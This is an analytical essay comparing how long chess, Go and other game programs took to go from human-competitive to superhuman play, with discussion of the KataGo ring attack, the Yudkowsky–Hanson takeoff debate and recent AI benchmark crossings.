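*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* uses the ring attack to argue that Go programs are probably not superhuman. Shin would probably win most of his even games against the KataGo of 2022 if he learned Pelrine's method. AlphaGo may well have had the same weakness, because programs built on its method share it, but nobody can check without a copy of it. On this view, the date for superhuman Go should be later than 2017, and perhaps no program had reached that level even by 2024.

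A Go program's average strength and worst-case strength can be treated as separate quantities. Average strength is how well the program does in the games good players normally play against it, while worst-case strength is how well it does against an opponent who has searched for its weak spots. Tseng and colleagues define one standard for worst-case strength, which they call human robustness. A program fails this standard if an ordinary competent player, taking over at the right moment and without hindsight, would consistently do much better. Every program they tested fails, because an amateur could save the ring of stones virtually every time.

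Separate dates for average and worst-case strength fit the evidence better than a single date. The 2017 date can still stand for average strength. Professionals used KataGo for three years without anyone exploiting the ring, as far as the researchers know, and the 2022 network was the same before and after they found it, so moving the date would record when people discovered the weakness rather than when the program became strong. The test was also unusually severe because the network was frozen, while a professional who lost a ring once would watch for it in the next game. In worst-case strength, Go programs had not reached even a good amateur's level by May 2024, at least in positions with rings.

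### Blind spots in chess engines

Chess engines are known to have trouble with fortresses, positions where the weaker side has a defence the stronger side cannot break. An engine may show a large advantage and move its pieces back and forth without making progress. It can miss a win this way, but it usually still draws. There seems to be no publicly known method that lets an amateur beat a top chess engine as regularly as Pelrine beat KataGo.

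The kind of search may be part of the reason. In a sample of KataGo's losses at ordinary search levels, its last chance to save the ring came about six moves before the capture on average. An alpha-beta engine routinely searches further ahead than that and would be unlikely to miss such a large loss of material. Leela Chess Zero seems more likely to have a similar weakness because, like AlphaZero, it depends on its network to choose which moves to search.

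The date for superhuman chess has held up against some deliberate preparation by a champion, since Kramnik had a copy of Deep Fritz before it beat him in 2006. Ke Jie had no copy of AlphaGo to study. But a few weeks of practice is a very small search compared with the million games it took to expose the ring weakness in Go programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* left the same test in other games to future work and acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

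## Which gaps in the chess and Go timelines last about ten years?

The eight and a half years between Deep Thought's win over Bent Larsen and Deep Blue's win over Kasparov are the only gap of about ten years that runs from a program's first win over a strong player to a match victory over the best player. The same interval in Go lasted nineteen months. The other ten-year gaps measure something else, such as the delay between chess and Go or a forecast that turned out wrong.

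### The intervals side by side

The table applies the same thresholds to both games and then adds the other intervals that people have compared.

| Interval | Game | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First even win over a grandmaster or professional to match win over the world's best player | Chess | November 1988 | May 1997 | 8½ years |
| The same | Go | October 2015 | May 2017 | 19 months |
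| First even win to superhuman play | Chess | November 1988 | 2004 to 2006 | 16 to 18 years |
| The same | Go | October 2015 | 2017 | 15 months to 2 years |
| First even win to uncontested play | Chess | November 1988 | Between 2007 and 2016 | 18 to 28 years |
| The same | Go | October 2015 | January 2018 at the latest | 27 months at most |
| Deep Blue's match win to the rating crossover | Chess | May 1997 | June 2006 | 9 years |
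| Superhuman chess to superhuman Go | Both | June 2006 | 2017 | 11 years |
| Deep Blue's match win to AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol | Both | May 1997 | March 2016 | Nearly 19 years |
| Monte Carlo tree search to an even win over a top professional | Go | 2006 | March 2016 | About 10 years |
| Nine-stone win over a professional to an even win over a top professional | Go | August 2008 | March 2016 | 7½ years |
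| Coulom's forecast of superhuman play | Go | 2014 | About 2024 | 10 years predicted, 3 observed |
| Lee's defeat to Shin Jin-seo's handicap match | Go | March 2016 | July 2026 | Just over 10 years |

The dates for uncontested play are those of the first known handicap games between top players and leading programs. In chess, Hikaru Nakamura played such games in 2016, but at any time after Vladimir Kramnik's defeat in December 2006, players may have given up hope of winning without a handicap. In Go, Ke Jie was already receiving a two-stone handicap against a program in January 2018.

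The chess interval of eight and a half years depends heavily on a single game. If Kasparov had drawn the last game in 1997, the match would have ended 3–3. A computer did not win a match against a reigning champion again until 2006, so the interval might have been twice as long.

The nine years from Deep Blue's win to the rating crossover reflect both the time PC software needed to catch up with special-purpose machines and the difference between winning a match and leading in ratings. No program climbed from one level to another during that time.

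The eleven years between superhuman chess and superhuman Go are a better measure of Go's lag than the more familiar gap between Deep Blue's victory and AlphaGo's win over Lee. That gap is much longer because Deep Blue won seven to nine years before chess programs were clearly superhuman, while AlphaGo beat Lee only about a year before Go programs were.

Go does have a ten-year gap, from the invention of Monte Carlo tree search in 2006 to Lee's defeat, but programs still played at amateur level when it began. Even the program that won with nine stones in 2008 played at only about 1 kyu. It is reasonable to say that Go programs took ten years to pass the best players if the count starts in 2006, but that figure is about six times too long if the count starts with the first win over a professional.

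Coulom's ten years were an expectation about the future, and the decade since 2016 is just the age of a result.

### From beginner to the best player

The intervals are much longer if they start from beginner-level play. For chess, AI Impacts estimates about 49 years, from Alex Bernstein's program in 1957 to Rybka in 2006. For Go, Grace gives more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 to 2017.

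The early data are weak in both games. The chess estimate starts from an unsourced rating of 800 for Bernstein's program. A graph in a 2002 article by L. Stephen Coles, also unsourced, shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, years before any computer had played a complete game of ordinary chess. AI Impacts chose the later date partly to avoid exaggerating how wide the human range is.

For Go, the limit of 1987 comes from informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, and on the Go wiki Sensei's Library. Fotland warned that the early figures are poor because programs tended not to play in human tournaments and so had no ratings. A 1983 article had already put the best programs at 20 kyu, well inside the human range, which begins at 30 kyu. The first Go program dates from 1968, so the climb took between 34 and 49 years.

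The upper figure equals the estimate for chess, so the record does not show that Go programs crossed the whole human range faster, but they were much faster at the top of it. Chess programs took about a third of their 49 years to go from the first win over a grandmaster to superhuman play, while Go programs took at most 6 percent of their time for the equivalent step.

AI Impacts also counts the years of progress beyond the best human. Its 2020 pages list three years for Go and, for chess, 11 years in the summary but at least 14 in the text. These intervals have no natural end, so each would be six years longer if measured six years later.

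### Testing the 2017 date for Go

Grace's argument for 2017 rests on AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over Master, and it holds only if Master could have won more than 11 percent of its games against Ke Jie.

Because the score comes from only 100 games, AlphaGo Zero's true winning rate against Master could plausibly have been anywhere from 81 to 94 percent. That would put the required score between 6 and 19 percent, rather than at 11 percent. Even at 19 percent, Master would have won all three games in Wuzhen only about one time in 150. Silver and colleagues also gave the programs two-hour time limits, so the conditions resembled those of a serious human match.

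A larger worry is that a program that beats another program may not beat people. The ring attacker, for example, beats KataGo but loses to novices. This worry applies less to AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games against itself and so could not train against Master's particular weaknesses.

Master's record against Ke Jie supports the 2017 date even without this inference. Master had also won three online games against him in the winter, which made the full record 6–0. A program exactly as strong as Ke Jie would have a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six. Half of them were fast games, but Master also won its other 57 online games. It was probably superhuman by January 2017, fifteen months after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

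An even earlier date is possible. *New version of AlphaGo trained only by playing itself beats existing AlphaGo*, a 2017 post on a video-game forum, puts Ke Jie at about 3,660 and Lee Sedol at about 3,500. DeepMind rated the version that beat Lee at 3,739, slightly above Ke Jie. But that rating adds little to the match result, because a 4–1 score corresponds to a lead of 240 points, and adding 240 to Lee's 3,500 gives almost the same number. Five games are far too few to establish a lead of 80 points over Ke Jie. If the rating was right, the passage from human-competitive to superhuman Go took five months.

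### Dividing the distance by the pace

If programs improve at a steady rate, the length of any climb follows from a simple division:

years = difference in rating / points gained per year

At the long-run chess rate of 37.6 points a year, a program would take 55 years to climb the 2,082 points from a beginner's 800 to Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882. It would take nine years to climb the 350 points from a typical grandmaster's 2500 to about Kasparov's peak. Reaching that level from 2300, where a program can already win some games against grandmasters, would take nearly fifteen years.

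Other estimates of the pace give shorter times. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) puts the historical rate at about 50 points a year, which gives 42 years for the whole range and seven for the top 350 points. At the Swedish list's rate of 57 points a year, the whole range would take 37 years and the top 350 points would take six. On that list, programs actually took about seven years to get from 2500 to Kasparov's rating.

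The division therefore explains why a gap of six to nine years recurs in chess. The last 350 points make up 17 percent of the human range, so a program that improves steadily over half a century will take several years to gain them. But the 55-year figure does not independently support AI Impacts' 49 years, because both rely on mostly the same early ratings.

For Go, the calculation requires ratings for Fan Hui and Ke Jie. The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui was rated 3,144 and beat him 8–2. That score corresponds to a rating difference of about 240 points, so his rating on that scale was roughly 2,900. Ke Jie's rating of 3,660 was about 760 points higher. Closing that gap in nineteen months implies a rate of 480 points a year, nearly thirteen times the chess rate.

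That rate is the rating gap between Fan Hui and Ke Jie divided by the time between their matches, so it doesn't measure how fast AlphaGo improved. AlphaGo was already stronger than Fan Hui in October 2015 and needed only about 520 more points, or 330 a year, to match Ke Jie, but it went well past him. DeepMind's ratings for the programs rose by 1,714 points between the two matches, or more than 1,000 a year, though games between related programs probably exaggerate the gain.

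The same division shows how long the climb would have taken at the pace Go programs had kept before AlphaGo:

| Climb | Distance | Earlier pace | Time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, typical grandmaster to Kasparov's peak | 350 points | 37.6 points a year | 9 years |
| Go, Fan Hui to Ke Jie | 760 points | 84 points a year | 9 years |
| Go, Fan Hui to an ordinary professional 9 dan | 2⅓ stones | 0.8 stones a year | 3 years |

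The nine-year figure for Go mixes two rating scales, so it does not show that both climbs should have taken nine years or that AlphaGo skipped most of the second. The same mistake makes AlphaGo's first version look fourteen years ahead of its time. The calculation in stones uses one scale throughout. It starts from professional 2 dan, equal to amateur 6⅔ dan, and uses the average gain between August 2008 and March 2015.

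Three years is the better estimate, though Ke Jie was somewhat stronger than an ordinary 9 dan. The estimate also assumes that programs would have returned to their average pace after three years with hardly any visible progress. At the rate Coulom's forecast implied, a third of a stone a year, the same improvement would have taken seven years.

### Why the passage was quicker in Go

The narrow range of professional strength is one explanation. On the scale used by computer-go.info, 38 grades separate a 30-kyu beginner from a professional 9 dan, and professionals span only the top 2⅔ grades, or 7 percent of the range. Programs that gained nearly a stone a year would have passed through the professional ranks in about three years without any breakthrough.

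The professional range looks much wider when measured by results. With a deficit of 760 points, Fan Hui would expect to score about 1 percent against Ke Jie, while an ordinary grandmaster would have scored 12 percent against Kasparov. The range can be narrow in stones and wide in results because one stone makes a large difference between players this strong. At that level, a program that gains a stone a year increases its chances of winning very quickly. So the narrow range explains part of the speed, but only because Go programs had been gaining stones at a good pace.

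Deep learning shortened an already short climb in playing strength. Constantin (2017) doubted this in *Performance Trends in AI*, writing that deep learning had not yet "proven itself better than trendline" in chess or Go. She attributed much of AlphaGo's strength to its hardware and training data. But her Go figures ended with the version that beat Fan Hui, so they left out Master, which was much stronger on far less hardware.

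Neural networks did not at first produce a similar leap in chess, and an example from Constantin helps explain why. Giraffe, a chess engine that Matthew Lai built around deep learning in 2015, had a rating of 2412, about the level of the best PC programs in the late 1990s. A learned evaluation in chess had to compete with alpha-beta programs that were already superhuman after decades of work, whereas Go had no strong alternative.

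Money also mattered, but chess had a large corporate backer too, and IBM's years of investment in Deep Blue produced slower gains. According to Internet Chess Club, the 1996 machine had 256 chess chips and the 1997 machine had 480. By the Deep Blue team's rule of 200 rating points for every tenfold increase, the extra chips would add about 55 points. AlphaGo gained more than 900 points when DeepMind moved the same program from its smallest configuration to the one that played Fan Hui.

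Brundage suggests that the timing of such an investment can determine how long a program takes to go from human-competitive to superhuman play. If the investment had come ten or twenty years later, he writes, better hardware might have taken the same algorithms from amateur to superhuman play "in one leap". Those algorithms would probably not have produced a superhuman program at all ten or twenty years earlier. If he is right, the change took nineteen months partly because DeepMind chose to start when the available hardware was just enough for professional strength.

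The comparison is also uncertain because a grandmaster and a Go professional are not equivalent opponents. Larsen had once been among the best players in the world, while Fan Hui ranked around 600th. A chess player with Fan Hui's chances against the champion would have been rated only about 2,090. Programs reached that level in the early 1980s. Measured from then, chess programs took more than twenty years to become superhuman, which makes Go's progress look even faster by comparison.

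Go programs may have become human-competitive years before anyone noticed. Chess programs entered human tournaments, where they could play grandmasters without a handicap. Leading Go programs usually received a large handicap against professionals, so their chances in even games went untested.

In March 2012, Zen's best win suggested a strength of about 5½ dan, less than one stone below the weakest professionals. A stone is worth roughly 215 rating points, so Zen would have won about a quarter of its even games against them. In 2014, Crazy Stone won one of four even games against Franz-Josef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan a third of a stone below professional 1 dan on the same scale.

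If Go programs became human-competitive in 2012, they took about five years to become superhuman instead of less than two. The 2012 date is an inference from handicap games, many of which the programs lost, so October 2015 remains the first proven date. With either date, Go programs passed through the top of the human range much faster than chess programs did. The narrowness of that range and the programs' earlier pace of improvement explain why this took only a few years, and DeepMind's method and resources probably explain why the last part was so quick.

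### Draughts, shogi and StarCraft

Progress in English draughts, known as checkers in North America, was slow, as it was in chess. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the first program to 1951 and beginner level to about 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated his program on television. It dates superhuman play to 1994, about 38 years after beginner level, but notes that its sources contradict each other.

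The 1962 win by Samuel's draughts program over Robert Nealey is a misleading milestone. An IBM publication described Nealey as a former Connecticut champion, but he did not win that title until 1966, and no recognised master had ever won it. Taking the game as the start of human-competitive draughts would give an interval of 32 years.

The 1994 date is also doubtful. The program Chinook first challenged the champion, Marion Tinsley, in London in 1992 (TheArticle, *‘Freestyle Chess’ versus Draughts*). In their 1994 rematch they drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because of pancreatic cancer, and Chinook received the title. The six draws showed that Chinook was close to Tinsley's level but not that it had passed him. By 2007 Chinook's creator, Jonathan Schaeffer, and his team had worked out how to guarantee at least a draw from the starting position, and *Checkmate for checkers* (Geller,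 2007) reported that their program was unbeatable. Those 13 years separate a drawn match from perfect play, which no chess or Go program is known to have reached.

Shogi programs followed the same path as chess programs about a decade later, and had only recently beaten human champions when AlphaZero appeared in December 2017. *Truth from Zero* compares AlphaZero's rating of nearly 4,500 with 2,703 for the best human in November 2017, but the ratings come from separate scales, so the difference between them doesn't measure AlphaZero's lead. The dates suggest that shogi lagged chess by about as long as Go did, but they don't show how long shogi programs took to get from their first win against a professional to beating the best players.

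Brundage found a much shorter transition in Atari video games, where programs were roughly as good as people only in about 2014 and 2015. By early 2016 their average score across the games was around 600 percent of the human score. The human score came from a professional game tester, not the best player of each game, so the comparison can show that programs quickly passed a competent person, but not when they passed the best one.

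AI may also have taken about twenty years to cross the human range in StarCraft, a strategy game in which players build and command armies in real time. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) estimates about 21 years, from 1998 to 2018, but the starting date is an impression based on private conversations with people who write such programs. A table on the same page labels the end point superhuman, while the text describes only a high professional level.

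The end point is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which beat the professional Dario Wünsch 5–0 on 12 December 2018 and the stronger Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) by the same score a week later. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019), Korzekwa examines whether those games were fair. AlphaStar could see all the visible parts of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera around. It also gave commands directly, without a mouse, so it never clicked in the wrong place.

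Korzekwa concludes that speed was probably the main reason AlphaStar beat MaNa, even though DeepMind had limited its speed. He found that professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat. AlphaStar reached almost 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa, with perfect accuracy. In their second game AlphaStar averaged only 180 actions a minute to MaNa's 270, but many of MaNa's actions were harmless switching between groups early in the game, while AlphaStar was fastest in battles.

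In January 2019 a version with a restricted camera lost to MaNa, who exploited its poor handling of its units. That version had trained for only half as long, so the loss cannot be attributed to the camera alone. DeepMind later imposed a stricter speed limit. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* gives the limit as 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute, which is within the range that Korzekwa measured for professionals in combat.

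Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that AlphaStar ranked in the top 0.15 percent of Europe's 90,000 players in 2019, or roughly the best 135. It still could not beat the very best players. For StarCraft, 2018 is therefore at most the year AI became competitive with humans under favourable conditions, and the 21 years do not measure how long it took to reach superhuman strength.

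## What do the two timelines imply for AI outside games?

The chess and Go timelines are relevant to how long AI will take to go from matching ordinary people at most kinds of work to surpassing the best of them. They are of little use for predicting when AI will first match ordinary people. Someone can be confident about one of these forecasts and have no idea about the other, though people often merge them.

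Eliezer Yudkowsky held such a mixed view in his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which began in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes him on when machine intelligence would arrive: "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". But he expected that at some point in its development an AI would, within weeks or hours, become far smarter than anything else.

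*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that included a separate question about how soon human-level AI would become superhuman. Experts were told to assume that an AI roughly as capable as a typical person in most professions already existed. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and a 75 percent chance within 30 years. The group of most-cited AI researchers gave 5 and 50 percent.

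Chess programs reached the level of an average American tournament player in 1968 and took nearly four more decades to surpass the best players. Go programs surpassed the best players about eleven years after matching mid-level club players, but less than two years after first beating a professional. A forecast of how long AI will take to go from human level to superhuman therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies which people count as human level.

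### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky's expectation of a fast crossing rests partly on a drawing. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he places a mouse, a chimp, a "village idiot" and Einstein on a scale of intelligence. All four are near the left end, and the scale continues far to the right. He argues that all human brains have the same parts, so Einstein's can differ from the village idiot's only by small adjustments, while a chimp's differs far more in design. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and told him that Einstein should be far to the right.

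The drawing compares brains. It becomes a forecast only with the added assumption that a small difference in design takes little work to engineer, so an AI that reaches the level of the village idiot will pass Einstein soon afterwards. Katja Grace tested this assumption against the record in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015). She points out that chess programs took about four decades to climb from beginner level past Kasparov, and backgammon programs took about two. She thought that machine translation and self-driving cars were also moving gradually through the human range.

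AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds evidence that people's performance varies widely. William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Runners have nearly identical bodies, but the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Although some crossings of the human range took decades, AI Impacts found that programs went from untrained to trained human level at classifying ImageNet photographs in three years.

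Grace's evidence is more direct than Yudkowsky's, because she looks at development time itself, while he infers it from brains. But her evidence comes mostly from board games, and AI Impacts warns against concluding much from the width of the human range. Harmful mutations can make brains worse, just as breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, whether or not the machine was hard to design. People would therefore differ a great deal in ability even if human-level intelligence were easy to improve.

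Grace also gives a reason why general AI might cross the range faster than chess programs did. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 rating points from each doubling of computing power. She makes a very rough estimate of what doubling the size of a human brain would add:

1. Brain size has a standard deviation of about 10 percent, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale.
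2. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third, so seven standard deviations of size correspond to about two of intelligence.
3. One standard deviation of chess strength is about 300 points. If half of the gain in intelligence carries over to chess, two standard deviations add about 300 points.

At 300 points per doubling, an AI would cross a range of 2,000 points in about seven doublings, compared with 33 to 67 at the rate for chess programs. The argument is weakest where it extrapolates from a correlation among people with ordinary brains, which does not show what would happen to someone whose brain doubled in size. Grace herself calls the correlations problematic.

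The blogger Scott Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's data. His essay *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* considers several ways to reconcile the two. In one, AI is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its average performance stays within the human range for a long time. Self-driving cars, for example, react faster than people but handle ice or stray animals badly. Go programs are an extreme case of this unevenness, since they can beat champions and still lose a ring of stones that an amateur would save.

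The explanation Alexander found most promising is that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences between people are large. He imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If an AI project advanced at a steady rate and took five years to reach the chimp's level, it would need another 20 to reach the average person's and 25 more to reach Einstein's. He found it less reassuring that evolution went from apes to humans quickly, because intelligence may therefore be easy to increase once the basic design exists.

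His numbers are invented and can't settle the dispute, but they show that both sides could be right about their own evidence. Human brains can be nearly identical in design while human performance varies enormously. Brain anatomy is therefore a poor guide to how much work it takes to raise an AI's performance, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

### People with the same training

Magnus Carlsen would beat a casual player largely because he has practised for several hours a day since he was five. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* uses this example to argue that the dispute confuses competence with the ability to learn. People differ enormously in what they can do now, but the essay claims that they would learn new tasks at roughly equal rates if they had the same background and motivation.

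A comment under Grace's essay applies the same distinction to AI. If developers train a general language model on British history and it becomes much better at answering questions about the subject, the improvement reflects the effect of special training, not the difference between a weak general model and a strong one. Chess may exaggerate that effect, because people tend to compete at things that reward practice.

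If this is right, progress should be measured across the range of skill among fully trained people rather than the climb from beginner to champion, since a program can have as much practice as its developers can pay for. In chess, grandmasters are the closest to such a group, and programs on the Swedish rating list took about seven years to gain the 350 points between a typical grandmaster and Kasparov. Go programs crossed the professional range in less than two years, and would have needed about three at their earlier pace.

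These figures are probably too low, because grandmasters and professionals are also unusually talented. Nobody has given a random group of people a professional's training from childhood, so we don't know what level they would typically reach. If it is about 3 dan in Go, programs matched them in 2011 and became superhuman about six years later. If it is master level in chess, programs matched them in the early 1980s and took more than twenty years to become superhuman. Assuming equal training therefore narrows the human range, but chess programs still crossed it slowly.

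The game records show how long AI took to go from human-competitive to superhuman play, but they don't measure the same transition in learning ability. Within three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games and overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* estimates that Lee had played about 50,000 games in his life. AlphaGo Zero therefore needed roughly a hundred times as many games as Lee, so it was still well below human level at learning from a limited number of games when its play was already superhuman.

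One reader of Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on AlphaGo Zero estimated that people had played about five trillion games of Go in its history, assuming 120 million players with 44,000 games each. On that estimate, humanity needed a million times as many games as AlphaGo Zero to reach a lower standard. Other readers objected that the number of games matters little for people, who learn by solving problems and discussing positions. Most of those five trillion games also added nothing to what experts knew, so the number of games Lee himself played is a better comparison.

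### What AlphaGo Zero was evidence for

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson expected progress to come from many companies sharing tools and accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that AlphaGo Zero favoured his side. The program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. A single laboratory had built it from simple parts and pulled far ahead of everyone else. Within two years, Go programs had gone from not threatening professionals to being "so strongly superhuman they're not really bothering any more".

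The history of game programs supports the last point best. Go programs became superhuman within two years of first beating a professional without a handicap, and they did it without improving their own code. Yudkowsky exaggerates the starting point, though, because programs had been beating top professionals with a four-stone handicap since 2012.

His point about human knowledge is weaker. DeepMind showed that a program could do without such knowledge, but Master, which started from human games, had already made most of the gain over the version that beat Lee.

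DeepMind led other developers, but only briefly. Yudkowsky suggested that nobody else could readily build AlphaGo Zero, because they lacked Google's special chips or DeepMind's unusual expertise. But by January 2018 Tencent's Fine Art had beaten Ke Jie while giving him a two-stone handicap, and KataGo followed in 2019. DeepMind had also borrowed its tree search and its type of network from earlier work. After DeepMind published its methods, what followed looks like the sharing of tools that Hanson expected.

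Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes another of Yudkowsky's arguments, that an earlier AI can contain 19 of the 20 critical ideas without having 95 percent of the later one's ability. The page raises the question of whether progress also jumped inside DeepMind, where unpublished versions may have filled the gaps. The published results partly answer this. Removing any one of the first AlphaGo's three main parts made it much weaker, so a single missing idea could make a large difference. But DeepMind's best version also improved in at least three further steps over the next two years, and outsiders saw a more sudden change than the developers did.

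Hanson replied two days after Yudkowsky's essay. He agreed that AlphaGo Zero was an impressive new tool, but compared it with older simple tools, such as methods for sorting lists, that also outperform people at particular tasks. Software that does many things usually combines simple tools in very complicated ways. He doubted that adding one more tool would be enough for an AI to compete across the whole economy, which was the subject of the debate. On this view, it hardly matters whether progress in Go was sudden, because Go is one narrow task.

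This is a good objection to using Go as evidence of foom, and AlphaZero only partly weakens it. AlphaZero's method worked for Go, chess and shogi, so it was not limited to one game. But all three games share the properties that make learning easy, and in chess the method produced only a small lead over Stockfish.

Hanson's wider forecast has proved less accurate. He wrote in the same reply that, at past rates of progress, AI as broadly capable as people might take centuries. General-purpose language models have since matched experts on tests in several unrelated subjects, which is closer to one simple tool doing many jobs than he expected. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that large, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind.

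*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the predictions the two made between 2008 and 2013 and put Hanson slightly ahead. Yudkowsky was right that hand-entered databases of facts would not lead to machine intelligence. Hanson was right that AI designs would converge and developers would share improvements. He was also right that computing power would matter a great deal, whereas Yudkowsky had suggested that a roughly human-level mind could perhaps run on a desktop computer from 1996.

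Later leads among language models also look modest. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, first commented under Yudkowsky's essay that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, resembled AlphaGo Zero in that a simple design with a lot of computing power beat more specialised programs. A year later he judged that GPT-3 had been only a year or two ahead of everyone else.

The speed of AlphaGo's rise may also be hard to repeat because DeepMind put far more people and hardware on Go than earlier groups had. Developers of general AI already spend heavily, so they have less room for a similar increase just as their systems pass human level. AI that did much of the research itself could provide such an increase, but Go offers no precedent for this because AlphaGo did not design its successors.

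### Which features of games carry over

*AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) argues that Go is easy for a computer to learn in every way except its huge number of possible moves. The rules are fully known, nothing is hidden or random, simulating a game takes little compute, and the result is simple to score.

Even so, people who knew this disagreed about whether AlphaGo Zero's method would work in chess, which has the same properties. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected it to work with almost no changes. Another commenter thought that fast search would beat neural networks and suspected that the best chess program might not use a neural network at all. AlphaZero beat Stockfish less than two months later, though with far more processing power, as the commenter fairly pointed out.

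The properties carry over unevenly to other kinds of work:

| In chess and Go | Mathematics | Programming | Open-ended research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Yes, for proofs in a formal language | Yes for the code, rarely for what the user wants | No |
| A clear winner | A computer can check a formal proof, but not whether a theorem is interesting | Tests catch many errors and miss others | Experts may disagree for years |
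| Unlimited self-play | A program can generate problems and attempt them | A program can write code and run it | Experiments take time, money and often equipment |

Mathematics is the field closest to a game. AlphaProof, another DeepMind program, was trained in a similar way to AlphaZero, but on proofs in a formal language. With a companion program for geometry, it scored 28 of 42 points, the silver-medal standard, at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, note that experts first had to translate the problems into the formal language and that the programs needed days of computing.

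A year later Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, a certified gold-medal standard, working in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. Formal rules had helped AI reach a high standard, but a later system could do without them at the level of a school contest. This gives less reason to expect that a lack of exact rules will prevent fast progress in other fields.

Programming is less like Go and chess than it seems. On SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can fix faults in real software, the best score rose by 67.3 percentage points in one year. Margondai and colleagues cite research showing that weak tests and leaked solutions may have inflated the scores severalfold, and that models had apparently memorised some of the software. A Go program can't win by passing a badly written test, although the early attack on KataGo exploited its scoring rules in a similar way.

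### Crossings since 2023

The table shows how quickly AI advanced on three of the well-known tests that now have scores for both people and AI. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and ARC-AGI-2 of visual puzzles in which the test-taker must work out an unfamiliar rule.

| Test | Human score | Earlier AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 65% for experts with or studying for a PhD | 39%, late 2023 | 87.7%, December 2024 |
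| Mathematical Olympiad | Medal standards set by students | Silver, 2024 | Gold, 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% on average | 3.0%, May 2025 | 84.6%, February 2026 |

Margondai and colleagues conclude from such cases that AI has repeatedly gone from well below an expert baseline to at or above it in one to two years. That is closer to Go's nineteen months than to the decades chess took, but the comparison is misleading in several ways.

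None of these tests measures the human range as a chess rating does. GPQA has an average score for experts, which rises to 74 percent after discounting mistakes they recognised themselves, but no score for the best scientist in each field. Beating the experts' average is more like beating an ordinary grandmaster than beating Kasparov. At the Olympiad, 35 points is seven short of a perfect score, and the contestants are teenagers. A gold medal shows that a program is competitive with excellent students, but not that it is better than the best mathematicians.

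ARC-AGI-2 comes closer to measuring ordinary people. Margondai and colleagues report that people succeeded in 62 percent of 13,405 recorded attempts, with a median time of 2.2 minutes. AI went from almost no correct answers to well above the average person in nine months. Each task was solved by at least some people, but that does not give the best individual's score, so it is unclear whether AI's 84.6 percent is above the top of the human range. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues still listed the test as one of the more durable human advantages, but they used AI results only up to the end of 2025, which were out of date within two months.

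Percentage scores also have a ceiling, so once a model answers nearly every question, the test can't show whether it is slightly or vastly better than people. Chess engines, by contrast, can keep gaining rating points. Test designers try to choose questions that current models fail and future models might answer, so measurement often begins shortly before models surpass people. Chess programs would also have appeared to surpass people quickly if measurement had begun when they could already beat some grandmasters.

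The one-to-two-year figure looks more general than it is because of how the cases were selected. The list includes a task only after AI has crossed the baseline. Tasks on which AI began improving at the same time but more slowly have no crossing time yet, so leaving them out makes the average too short.

Some reported crossings of human level are doubtful. In a Microsoft study, an AI system correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5 percent of 304 medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20 percent. The cases were unusually hard, and the physicians were generalists who could not use search engines or ask colleagues, so the result does not show how the system compares with the best specialists working normally.

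In GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience compared AI work with human work without knowing which was which. The best model of 2025 did at least as well as the human expert on just under half the tasks. This suggests that AI was competitive with experienced workers on those tasks, but not that it had surpassed the best of them.

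### Research and other long tasks

Whether AI or human experts do better at research can depend on how much time they have. RE-Bench gives AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) and human experts the same machine-learning research problems. Margondai and colleagues report that the top agents scored about four times as high as the experts with two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours. The date when AI overtakes experts on RE-Bench therefore depends on the time limit. In chess odds games, people also gain much more from extra time than the program does.

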